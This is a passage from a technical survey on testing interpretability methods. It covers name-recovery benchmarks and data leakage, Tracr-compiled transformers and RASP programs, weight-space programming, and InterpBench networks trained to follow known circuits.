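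The programmer's original name may not be the best one. Feitelson and colleagues asked a second group to choose which concepts a name should include, then choose words for those concepts, and then combine the words into a name. Two judges preferred this group's names to the first group's by a ratio of two to one. A tool that improves on the programmer's name would lose points in a test based on debug symbols.

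### Copied functions and familiar names

Programs share much of their code, so a naming tool can score well by recognising functions from its training data. The scores of DIRE and DIRTY fall by about half when the test includes only functions absent from that data. For both systems, no binary was in both the training and test data, but the same function could be in both because different programs can contain functions from the same library.

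The remedy is to remove duplicates and near-duplicates, and to keep all programs from one project together in either the training set or the test set. VarBERT's developers split their data by function, so functions from one program can appear in both sets. VarBERT scored much lower when Xu and colleagues used a stricter split, but they also used a different measure, so it is unclear exactly how much of the drop came from the split.

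A test without copies is harder than an analyst's actual work. Real programs contain library code, and a tool that recognises it saves time. The higher score, with copies included, is therefore a better guide to how many names an analyst can expect in a typical program. The score without copies is more useful for judging how the tool handles unfamiliar code. Testers can report both, but they still have to decide how similar two functions must be to count as copies.

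A new function can also contain familiar names. More than half the names in Xu and colleagues' data occur only once, while the most common occurs about 50,000 times. VarBERT's precision falls from 31.8% to 13.5% on names that are rare in its training data. An average over all variables hides this drop, but separate scores for common, rare and unseen names would show it. The drop matters because rare names often describe what is special about a program.

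### Source code that a model has already read

Test programs can also leak into a language model's pretraining data. GenNm builds on CodeGemma and CodeLlama, which had already been trained on large amounts of code. GenNm's developers could choose which decompiled functions to use for further training, but not what the two models had already been trained on. If that earlier data included a test program's source, GenNm might reproduce memorized names instead of inferring them from the decompiled code. Decompilation disguises the code, but text messages and unusual constants often survive and could identify the program.

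Removing duplicates from the decompiled training data doesn't solve this problem. The effect is also hard to measure, because the developers of many language models don't publish their training data. Testers can use only programs written after the model's training ended, although new programs often reuse old code. They can also write new programs for the test, as Koller and Schmidt did. Models trained before that benchmark was released can't have seen it, but later models may well train on it.

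### From open-source programs to malware

Malware is the hardest case for a fair sample. Abusabha and Hwang say that deliberate obfuscation makes decompilation harder, as does the variety of compilers and platforms. Obfuscation tools make a program more confusing without changing what it does, for example by adding useless instructions or by splitting and merging functions. A tester can apply such a tool to an open-source program and still know the original names. But once functions are split or merged, it can be unclear which source name belongs to which piece of code, as it is with inlined functions.

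Artuso and colleagues improved their system's results on malware fivefold by fine-tuning it on malware, which shows how poorly training on ordinary Ubuntu packages had prepared it. This suggests collecting malware with its original names, then training on some of it and testing on the rest. Such samples exist only where malware writers left the symbols in or the source code became public. Writers who take more care to hide their work remove the names and are probably also more likely to obfuscate the code, so the malware available for testing is likely to be easier to analyse than the rest.

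## Transformers compiled from written programs

Researchers can give a neural network an equivalent of debug symbols by writing a program and computing the network's weights from it, without training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this for transformers. It takes a program written in RASP, a small language introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) to express what a transformer can compute.

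### RASP, a language with a transformer's limits

A transformer keeps one vector for each input token. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them, so they work as a shared memory, called the residual stream. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions, and each of its heads computes a weighted average of what other positions contain. An MLP layer works on each position separately.

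RASP has operations that correspond to attention layers and to MLP layers. Its variables are sequence operations, or s-ops, which turn an input of *n* tokens into a sequence of *n* values. Two s-ops are built in. For the input `x a c x`, `tokens` returns the four letters, and `indices` returns the positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. An elementwise operation treats each position separately, as an MLP layer does. For example, `tokens == "x"` returns 1, 0, 0, 1 for this input.

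Only `select` and `aggregate`, used together, can move information between positions. `select` compares two sequences and produces a grid with a true or false value for every pair of positions. `aggregate` takes such a grid and a sequence and, for each row, averages the sequence's values at the selected positions. Together they do what an attention head does. `selector_width` counts how many positions each row selects. RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers.

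Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for reversing, counting and sorting tokens and for checking brackets. Their software calculates how many layers and heads a program needs but does not produce weights. To test this calculation, they trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks. On seven tasks, the best network was at least 99.5% accurate, but the attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one, a version of counting. On sorting, a network with one layer fewer than the program needs did just as well. It had apparently learned to count how often each token occurs and work out the order from the counts. A program that solves a task is therefore a poor guide to how a trained network solves it, even when the network has the predicted size and gives the same answers. Tracr avoids this problem by compiling the program into weights.

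### From a program to weights in six steps

Lindner and colleagues' main example is a program of three lines, `frac_prevs`:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

At each position, it computes the fraction of the tokens so far, including the current one, that are `x`. Tracr compiles it as follows.

1. Tracr traces the program into a graph with a node for each operation. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and `indices`.
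2. It works out which values each s-op can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are both limited. With inputs of at most three letters, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates the nodes one at a time, using a library of hand-designed components. `is_x` becomes a small MLP, while `prevs` and `frac_prevs` together become one attention head.
4. It assigns the components to layers, so that each value is ready before another component needs it.
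5. It builds the residual stream by giving every s-op dimensions of its own.
6. It merges components that share a layer and writes out the weight matrices.

Until the last step, Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension has a label. A numerical s-op gets one dimension, which contains its value. A categorical s-op gets a one-hot code, with one dimension for each possible value, exactly one of which is 1 while the others are 0. The input letters are encoded this way, in dimensions called `tokens:a`, `tokens:x` and so on.

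The dimensions of different s-ops are perpendicular, so there is no interference from superposition, and a reading along the `is_x` direction gives the exact value of `is_x`. Tracr reserves these dimensions in every layer, even where the program no longer needs the variable, much as GCC without optimisation keeps one stack slot per variable. Craft's list of labelled dimensions is the closest thing a network has to a symbol table, which pairs names with addresses in a program file.

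Tracr rejects programs that combine two selectors with "and" or "or", although RASP allows them. Lindner and colleagues could have made the compiler rewrite these programs automatically, but they chose not to, partly because each selector in the program would no longer have matched one attention head in the network. Tracr does merge consecutive elementwise operations, so if a program computes `a` from `tokens` and then `b` from `a`, the variable `a` may get no dimension.

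### A label for `is_x`

The compiled `frac_prevs` model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input embedding, which covers the letters, their positions and a constant 1. The other two are `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The table shows some of the dimensions for the input `x a c x` after the last layer.

| Dimension | `x` | `a` | `c` | `x` | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
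| `tokens:x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Input embedding |
| `indices:1` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Input embedding |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | First MLP layer |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Second attention layer |

The first attention layer and the second MLP layer do nothing. They exist only because attention and MLP layers have to alternate, starting with attention. In the second attention layer, the head gives the same score to the current position and all earlier ones. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights that add up to 1, so the other positions get practically no weight. At the last `x`, the head averages 1, 0, 0 and 1 and writes 1/2. If each name stands for a direction of length 1, the complete vector at that position is

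h = `tokens:x` + `indices:3` + `one` + `is_x` + ½ `frac_prevs`

This has the same form as the sum of feature directions in the theory of superposition, except that here every term has a known name.

Suppose a tester ran the labelling routine of Paulo and colleagues on the `is_x` dimension after the first MLP layer. The excerpts would show an activation of 1 on every `x` and 0 on everything else. A language model given only `x a c x` might label the dimension "the first and last letters". A few more inputs, such as `a x x c`, would rule out that label, and the new one would probably be "the letter x".

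The tester can compare this label with the program's definition, `tokens == "x"`. Unlike a debug symbol such as `pb`, the definition specifies the correct value at every position of every input, so a label worded differently is correct if it implies the same values. The tester can also check all the label's predictions, because there are only 340 inputs of one to four letters from `a`, `b`, `c` and `x`.

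A language model usually makes these predictions, and it adds its own mistakes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that most of GPT-3.5's mistakes were on explanations about form, such as spelling, because the model has no direct access to the letters in a token. For `is_x`, a one-line script can make the predictions instead.

`frac_prevs` is harder to label. Its value is above zero at every position from the first `x` onwards, so a labeller might write "any position once an x has appeared". This label would get perfect scores for detection and fuzzing, which ignore the strength of activation. In simulation, predicting 1 from the first `x` onwards and 0 before it correlates at 0.83 with the true values over the 340 inputs, a score that few of OpenAI's explanations for GPT-2 neurons matched. But the program shows that the label is wrong, because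 the label leaves out the fraction.

A better choice of excerpts might help the labeller notice the fraction. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) draws its excerpts evenly from ten bands of activation strength. But it scores the labels by detection and fuzzing, so a label that omits the fraction would still score as well as one that includes it.

A correct label can fit more than one unit. After the first MLP layer, `is_x` has the same values as `tokens:x`, so "the letter x" is right for both. In the program, `tokens:x` is part of the input, while `is_x` is a computed result that a later layer uses. Someone with only the activations would have to notice that `is_x` is empty in the earlier layers to tell them apart.

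No published study appears to have run a natural-language labelling method on Tracr models, but researchers have used the models to test other methods. Lindner and colleagues mention one that finds circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two programs that detect the letter pair `ab` in different ways. The compiled models' outputs agree at all 98 positions of the 30 possible strings of one to four letters, but the compiler's record shows that the models compute those outputs differently. A tester could not find the right labels for the models' parts from the outputs alone.

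### What compression does to the answer key

To make compiled models more like trained ones, Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream from *D* dimensions to a smaller number *d*. They used a single matrix *W*, which translates between the two sizes whenever a layer reads from the stream or writes to it. They froze all the other weights and trained only *W*, for 300,000 steps, to minimise the average over inputs *x* of

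loss(f(x), f̂(x)) + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x)‖²

Here f and f̂ are the outputs of the original and the compressed model, and hᵢ and ĥᵢ are their outputs at layer *i*. The first term trains the compressed model to give correct answers, and the second trains it to reach them by the same intermediate steps as the original.

The `frac_prevs` model works about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. Lindner and colleagues examined a version with 8 dimensions to see what *W* had kept. `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had dimensions to themselves, although the first two, which carry the same information, partly overlapped. The letters `a`, `b` and `c` had disappeared, since the task doesn't need them. The position dimensions overlapped with one another, which does little harm because only one of them is active at a time. Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, did not separate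 the useful variables from the useless ones. In this model *W* serves as a new symbol table, because it gives the new direction of each original dimension. A tester could train a sparse autoencoder on the compressed activations and check whether any latent recovers `is_x`.

Compression had a different effect on `sort_unique`, a program that sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, the program counts how many others are smaller and stores the count as `target_pos`. For the input `3 1 2`, the target positions are 2, 0 and 1. A second attention layer then moves each number to its target position. The compressed model sorts with nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original model is only about 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

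Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to `target_pos`. Tracr gives this variable a one-hot code, so with three positions the targets 0, 1 and 2 are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The compressed model uses only one dimension for `target_pos`, which suggests that it stores the target as a number. Both codes contain the information needed for sorting.

The change makes the compiler's annotations an incorrect answer key for a labelling test. They list a unit `target_pos:2` that is active exactly when a number belongs in position 2. A labeller that examined the compressed network correctly would report a single unit whose activation grows with the target position. That answer would be marked wrong, and labels that matched the annotations would be marked right even though they describe units the network no longer uses.

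Optimised machine code has a similar problem. For example, when Clang replaces a loop with a formula, the loop counter disappears. But an optimising compiler changes a program in explicit steps, so its developers can make each step update the debug symbols and can repair any step that updates them wrongly. Gradient descent changed `target_pos` without any step that could be used to update the answer key. Lindner and colleagues found the new encoding by inspecting the layer outputs, so correcting the answer key would first require the kind of analysis that it is supposed to test.

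The change occurred even though the training penalised differences at every layer and adjusted only *W*. Other weightings of the two terms gave similar results. Lindner and colleagues considered using a separate matrix for each layer or training more of the weights, which might have produced more realistic models but would have given the network more ways to depart from the program.

### How many programs there are, and what kind

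RASP programs are slow to write because the language has no ordinary loops, so familiar algorithms have to be redesigned. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled *TracrBench*, a set of 121 programs with their compiled weights. They first asked GPT-4 to write each program from a description and an example, then wrote by hand all but the 49 it got right. Each program had to compile, give the right answers on 1,000 test inputs and pass Tracr's own validation. The compiled transformer then had to give the right answers on the same inputs, because Tracr can turn some valid programs into faulty weights.

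Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43. The largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters. A typical program has about six function calls, so the whole collection has on the order of a thousand operations, some of which only fetch the input. By comparison, Artuso and colleagues had about 10 million named functions from Ubuntu packages. A shortage of programmers may no longer be the main obstacle to enlarging the collection. In Thurnherr and Scheurer's test, the best model of 2024 wrote 57 of 101 programs correctly in RASP, compared with 96% in Python, and current models are far better at programming.

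Tracr's weights are much sparser and simpler than trained ones, and compiling more programs would not change this. Thurnherr and Scheurer therefore recommend their collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. InterpBench, a later benchmark, measured how the compiled weights differ from trained ones. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream in nearly all language models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) lists other assumptions in Tracr that do not hold for current architectures, including one about how models represent positions.

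Later compilers remove some of the limits on what a program can do. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) adds loops by using the same weights in every layer, so each pass through a layer is one step of the loop. For a function of several variables, Tracr builds a table of every combination of values, which soon becomes enormous, whereas ALTA's MLP layers store only the rules that the program needs. One ALTA program translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the compiled model needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units in its MLP layers.

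Each of these hidden units is active exactly when the conditions of one rule hold, so ALTA supplies an exact description for units that are usually hard to interpret. Some of these descriptions are not concepts that anyone would look for. ALTA's program for parity, which determines whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, passes a running result from left to right. One of its units is active when the current position is unfinished, its left neighbour is finished, the neighbour's result is 1 and the current digit is 0. A labeller would have to list all four conditions to describe this unit correctly.

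The list of units also depends on the compiler. ALTA represents a variable with two possible values in two dimensions, one for each value. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modifies the compiler to store such a variable in one dimension, as 0 or 1, so the same program has fewer units to label. A similar change arose in the compressed `sort_unique` model without anyone specifying it, but here the compiler's developers chose the encoding and know which one each network uses.

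Shaw and colleagues also found that training tends to produce different algorithms from the ones they had written. One of their two main programs for computing parity passes a result along the string and works for any length. The other counts all the ones in a single layer and checks whether the total is even. Transformers trained on examples behaved like the second program and failed when a string contained more ones than any string in training. They resembled the second program even though it needs 31 rules to handle the training data and the first needs only 7. Programs that people find natural may therefore be a poor sample of the algorithms in trained networks.

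Other projects insert compiled circuits into existing language models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* does this with exact logic circuits and no further training. The software blogger Willison (2026) reports that Drew Breunig, with help from Claude Opus 5.5, built an emulator of the processor in a Nintendo games console into the weights of Qwen3.5-4B. The emulator runs *Super Mario Bros.* very slowly. In such a model, a labeller would encounter known units among millions of unknown ones, as in real use, but the known units would still be parts of a digital circuit.

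### Turning weights back into programs

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a transformer to recover RASP programs from the weight matrices Tracr compiles them into. They generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them to provide examples. On 1,000 new programs, 91% of the model's answers compiled, 73% computed the same function as the original and 26% were identical to it. An often quoted figure of 30% identical answers comes from an easier test, in which the model received the correct program up to that point at every step.

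As with function names, a decompiled program can differ from the original and still be right. In one case the original program applied `abs(x)` and the decompiler wrote `x if x > 0 else 0`. These differ only for negative numbers, and `x` could not be negative in that program because it was a count. Thurnherr and Riesen add that different programs may compile to the same weights, in which case the weights would not be enough to identify the original program.

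The recovered programs have placeholder names such as `var4`, as decompiled machine code does. Thurnherr and Riesen say a person may need several minutes to work out what even a short one does. Another tool would have to supply meaningful names, and random programs have no original names to check them against. TracrBench would suit this test better because each of its programs implements an algorithm that someone described in words.

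In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can read small networks without such special training. They had models look at raw weights and name the game a network plays, the shape an image generator draws or the language a tiny transformer was trained on (*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, 2026). The correct answers are known because the researchers chose the training data. But these answers describe whole networks, and nobody knows the correct labels for the units inside. The best model scored 0.928 out of 1 on the reading tasks in *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), most of which also concern whole networks.

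The same work also produced networks with a documented design. Takehi and colleagues had Astra write the weights of game-playing networks directly, and Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. One of their networks plays Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. Astra decided what each unit should compute and described its design before setting the weights. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle towards that column.

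Goworek and colleagues then gave the weights, the rules and the game's source code to Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra. Both could analyse the weights with Python, but the researchers told them not to run the network. Each wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Their descriptions of the units also matched those in Astra's design. When the researchers withheld all information about the game, the two models still wrote programs that reproduced the network's outputs, and Opus 5.5 identified the ball, its trail and the paddle.

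This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing labels against a written design. The test was small, with only six units in the first layer, and one of the two readers was the model that had written the network. The design notes also aren't guaranteed to match the weights, as they would be with a compiler, because a model can describe one design and write the weights for another. Here, the decompiled programs confirm that the description was accurate. Goworek and colleagues suggest that networks written with a description of every unit could become test cases for interpretability methods.

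Models did worse on trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that the original experiments had not used, including one in which the player whacks moles that appear in nine holes. From the raw weights, Astra found all nine holes and named the game. But it incorrectly described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it. The player also has to choose the "do nothing" action while standing there. The positions of objects are easy to find in these networks because each first-layer weight belongs to a known square of the board, and a person can also see them in a simple heatmap. The comparison with the written network is not quite fair, since Astra had no Python for the trained ones. But the weights also differ. The written Breakout network uses about 4% of its weights, with values up to 1,000, and its units act as on/off switches. A network trained on the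 same game uses nearly all of its weights, with values below 9.

Written networks also work best on tasks that a short program can solve. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, and its three attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same size gives 97%.

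## Networks trained to follow a known circuit

Compiled and hand-written networks have a documented design, but their weights look little like those produced by ordinary training, which provides no documentation. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) try to combine realistic weights with a documented design. They choose a program and decide which part of the network will carry out each step, then train the network and penalise it for departing from this plan. A compiler writes debug symbols while it translates a program, whereas here the record is written first and the network is trained to match it.

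### Swapping activations between two inputs

The training relies on a test called an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and saves the activations of one component, such as an attention head. The researcher then runs the network on another input, the base, but replaces that component's activations with the saved ones and looks at how the output changes.

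*Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The network could add a and b first, or b and c first, and its answers alone aren't enough to tell which. Suppose the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 10, 20, 30. If a component holds a + b, swapping in its value from the source changes the network's answer to 30 + 3 = 33. If it holds b + c, the same swap gives 1 + 50 = 51. To test whether the component holds a + b, a researcher can make the same swap in a program that adds a and b first. If the program and the network give the same answers for many pairs of inputs, the component probably holds a + b.

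In 2022, Atticus Geiger and others turned this test into a training method called interchange intervention training. It rewards the network for matching the program under such swaps, so the component learns to do the job the researcher assigned to it.

### Why matching the program is not enough

Gupta and colleagues call their version strict interchange intervention training, and it uses three losses. Let *b* be the base, *s* the source and *y* the correct answer for *b*. N(b; U ← s) is the network's output on *b* when component *U*'s activations come from *s*, and P(b; V ← s) is the program's output on *b* when step *V*'s value comes from *s*.

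| Loss | What it compares | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | N(b) with y | Correct answers |
| Matched interventions | N(b; U ← s) with P(b; V ← s), where U is the component assigned to V | Each assigned component does its step |
| Strictness | N(b; W ← s) with y, where W has no assigned step | Components outside the circuit don't affect the answer |

The original method has only the first two. To show what can go wrong without the third, Gupta and colleagues use a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three components, here called A, B and C. Only A is supposed to do the computation. Suppose the network adds its components' outputs, and training has made A compute 3x, B compute x and C compute 2 − x. The table shows what happens with a base of 1 and a source of 5.

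| Swap | A | B | C | Network's output | Output required by the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 15 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 17 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 5 |

The network passes the first two tests perfectly, because B and C cancel whenever both process the same input. But the record would be wrong about all three components, since it assigns the whole formula to A, which only triples the number, and lists B and C as unused. A labeller who correctly described B as a copy of the input would be marked wrong when scored against the record.

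The strictness loss penalises the outputs 9 and 1, so it pushes B and C towards outputs that don't depend on the input, but not necessarily towards zero. If C always produces 2 and B always produces 0, every swap gives the required result, and A can keep computing 3x. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that outside components can still contribute a constant.

### The 86 models of InterpBench

InterpBench contains 85 small transformers based on RASP programs and one that completes sentences. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. Gupta and colleagues compile each program with Tracr and use the compiled network as the program *P*. The network they train has up to four attention heads per layer. They assign each step in a Tracr attention head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the trained network, and each step in an MLP to that layer's MLP. Tracr usually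 needs one or two heads per layer, so some heads in the trained network have no assigned step.

The remaining model does a simplified version of indirect object identification, a task researchers have studied at length in GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should answer "Mary". Its design has three steps, each taking up an entire layer. The first finds a name that occurs twice, the second passes that information on, and the third raises the probability of every name except the repeated one.

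Most of the published evaluation covers this model and 16 of the RASP models. Gupta and colleagues trained those 16 until they gave the required answer under every swap in a separate set of inputs. Training usually took between one and eight hours per model on a single graphics processor. Producing ground truth this way takes longer than compiling a program, which needs no training, but it is still far less work than analysing a trained network by hand.

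### Whether the circuit is really there

Gupta and colleagues checked the result by swapping one component at a time and counting how often the answer became wrong. In models trained with the strictness loss, most components outside the circuit never changed the answer, and the one with the largest effect changed it in 9% of cases. Components inside the circuit usually had large effects. In models trained without the strictness loss, components outside the circuit often had large effects too. The same measurement showed a less clean separation in GPT-2, where some components outside the circuit researchers had found by hand for identifying indirect objects mattered more than some inside it.

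One model has the opposite fault. Its program returns the input unchanged, and at least one component that the record lists as part of the circuit has practically no effect on the answer. A labeller who correctly called that component idle would contradict the record.

The models were also trained to withstand swaps, so other interventions make a more independent check. Mean ablation, which replaces a component's activations with their average over many inputs, gave almost the same results as swapping when applied to one component at a time. Zero ablation, which replaces the activations with zeros, did not separate the circuit from the other components as cleanly. In 8 of the 16 models, zeroing at least one component outside the circuit changed some answers. The worst model computes the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing brackets. Half of its outside components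 each changed the answer in at least 75% of cases when zeroed.

Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the circuits are not entirely true. They also say many researchers distrust zero ablation because it can give a component activations that the network never produces. A constant contribution, like the 2 from component C, would have the same effect, because zeroing removes it but averaging preserves it. In that case the record would still correctly show which components respond to the input, but the assigned components would not do all of the arithmetic.

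When Gupta and colleagues replaced the outputs of all components outside the circuit with their averages at once, many models got worse. Accuracy fell to 64% or below in two of the 14 classification models, and only two gave all the same answers as before. The model for `frac_prevs`, which outputs a fraction between 0 and 1, gave no answers within 0.05 of the correct fraction and 84% within 0.25. Constant outputs don't explain this decline, because averaging them should have changed nothing. Gupta and colleagues point out that changing many components at once can push any network into unfamiliar states, so part of the decline may come from the test itself.

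Another possible explanation is that training swapped only one outside component at a time, leaving the rest intact. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected that two unused heads could both do the same forbidden computation, with a later layer discarding whichever output didn't match. They changed the strictness loss so that each outside component has an independent 50% chance of being swapped. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for the 69 models they added later, but the detailed ablation results cover the earlier 16, so they don't show whether the change solved the problem.

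A correct circuit can also be uninteresting. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the models public at the time and found that some didn't work as intended and others had only memorised their answers. One program, for example, decides whether each word has an odd or even number of letters. The network receives each word as a single token and has no access to its letters, so it can only memorise the answer for every word in its vocabulary.

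### How far the models resemble ordinary ones

Gupta and colleagues measured realism in two ways. First, they compared the distribution of the weights with that of a network trained normally on the same task, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Second, they compared how the networks respond to pruning with ACDC, a method that works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. They replaced everything ACDC removed with averages, measured the remaining accuracy at different thresholds, and calculated how closely the results followed those of the normally trained network.

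| Network | Difference in weights from a normally trained network, for `frac_prevs` | Correlation with a normally trained network after pruning, average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained without the strictness loss | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Trained with the strictness loss | 0.16 | 0.80 |

By both measures, the strictly trained networks are much closer to normal ones than the compiled networks are. ACDC also tends to find the circuit more easily in compiled networks, which suggests that the trained ones make a harder and more useful test.

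But neither measure is strong evidence of how a network works. A histogram of weights ignores where each weight is, so shuffling all the weights in a matrix would ruin the network without changing the histogram. The correlation shows that two networks lose accuracy in a similar way under one pruning method, but they could do so while using different algorithms. In the second row of the table, networks that don't reliably contain the intended circuit look at least as natural by these measures as those that do. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences between the two kinds of training too small to support any claim.

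The comparison is also narrower than the benchmark. To keep the sizes equal, Gupta and colleagues used strictly trained networks with the same architecture as the compiled ones, without the extra heads of the released models. The normal networks were small transformers trained on the same simple tasks, and they differ from language models in almost every other respect. Even if the strictly trained networks matched the normal ones perfectly, the choice of algorithm would still be unrealistic. Weiss and colleagues and Shaw and colleagues both found that training often arrives at a different algorithm from the one a person wrote, and strict training is designed to prevent this.

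### What the benchmark can decide

Researchers have so far used InterpBench mainly to compare methods that find circuits. A method gives each connection a score, and the tester compares the scores with the known circuit. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. Random scores give an average AUROC of 0.5.

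Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for finding circuits, using networks whose circuits were known. ACDC did better than three of the others, including subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off. Earlier comparisons, based largely on circuits that researchers had found by hand, had not established which of these two was better. The new comparison did not show a clear difference between ACDC and EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients at several points between two inputs.

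However, the result depends on how the methods are scored. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran the five methods on 16 models and added two of their own. When they calculated AUROC from circuits of ten fixed sizes, EAP-IG had the highest median, and ACDC came no higher than fourth. When they used every available threshold instead, ACDC came first with 0.979 and EAP-IG second with 0.975.

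A method can also have a high AUROC and still make many errors, because the median circuit contains only 5.7% of a model's connections. One of the new methods had a median AUROC of 0.946. When Tan and colleagues limited it to the number of connections in the true circuit, about half of its choices were right, and it found slightly less than half of the circuit.

That method also uses the benchmark for both training and testing, as name recovery does with debug symbols. Tan and colleagues train a network on models with known circuits and then use it to find the circuits in new models. They had 25 models to train on, while naming systems train on hundreds of thousands of functions or more.

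InterpBench gave them fewer distinct circuits than its size suggests. One released model was defective, and after they merged the inputs of each attention head, as InterpBench's own scoring does, 48 models had the same circuit as one of eight others. Many of the programs apply a single function to each number, such as its square, cube or sine, and need the same connections whatever the function is. These models would not be duplicates in a labelling test, because "squares the number" and "takes the sine of the number" are different labels.

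Making new models is also difficult. Tan and colleagues applied strict training to 30 more programs from TracrBench. The trained network failed to reproduce its program on new inputs in 21 cases, and another program didn't compile within the time limit, which left eight usable models.

The best-known later use of the approach is in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It includes one network trained to follow a simplified indirect-object circuit. Training that network took 70 hours on a powerful graphics processor. The benchmark also includes four trained language models whose circuits are not known. For these models, it measures how well the part of the model that a method selects reproduces the behaviour of the whole.

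The two kinds of test can disagree sharply. One method swaps each connection separately and measures the exact effect. It scored best on GPT-2 for indirect objects, but on the network with the known circuit it scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given this slow method too few examples, and that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many change together. One known circuit is not enough to tell whether the low score is typical.

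Later work has not filled that gap. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB, in which three teams submitted eight new circuit-finding methods. The results table has a column for the known circuit, but it is blank for all the new methods.

### What the record offers a labeller

A compiled `frac_prevs` model has a separate dimension called `is_x`. For a strictly trained version, the record identifies only the first layer's MLP as computing `is_x` and one particular head in the second layer as computing `frac_prevs`. It doesn't identify which of the MLP's many neurons compute `is_x` or which direction in the MLP's output vector represents it. A sparse autoencoder might produce a dozen latents from this output, and the record has no labels for them.

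In an attention head, queries and keys determine which positions the head reads, and values determine what it copies from them. Strict training does not constrain how the head divides its work between these parts, so Gupta and colleagues score circuits only at the level of whole heads.

The coarse record does have one advantage over Tracr's annotations, which became wrong when compression changed how `sort_unique` stored target positions. Strict training doesn't constrain the encoding inside a component, and the record doesn't describe it, so a change in that encoding can't make the record wrong.

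A tester could still grade a description of a whole component, such as the head assigned to `frac_prevs`, against the program's definition, as with a compiled model. The tester would have to get that definition from the program, because the file released with each model lists only connections. The grade would also be only as reliable as the strict training, and the network for `frac_prevs` is the one that gave no accurate answers when the components outside the circuit were averaged.

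Gupta and colleagues say that InterpBench is unsuited to evaluating descriptions in natural language, which include feature labels. They think that a method for discovering features, such as a sparse autoencoder, should recover the values that the program computes. But they excluded sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate overlapping features, from their evaluation because each model performs one small task and has too few features to need superposition.

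### Several known circuits in one network

Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to create that overlap by training several circuits into the same network. They designed four tasks by hand:

- deciding whether a string of brackets is balanced;
- deciding whether it has more opening than closing brackets;
- removing repeated letters that stand next to each other;
- removing every letter that has occurred before.

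They first trained a separate network for each task, to check that a transformer could learn the circuit as designed. They then combined tasks, using a number at the start of each input to indicate the task and assigning one attention head to read it. Each circuit has its own attention heads, but several circuits share an MLP. They hoped that single neurons in this MLP would take part in unrelated tasks, as polysemantic neurons in language models seem to do.

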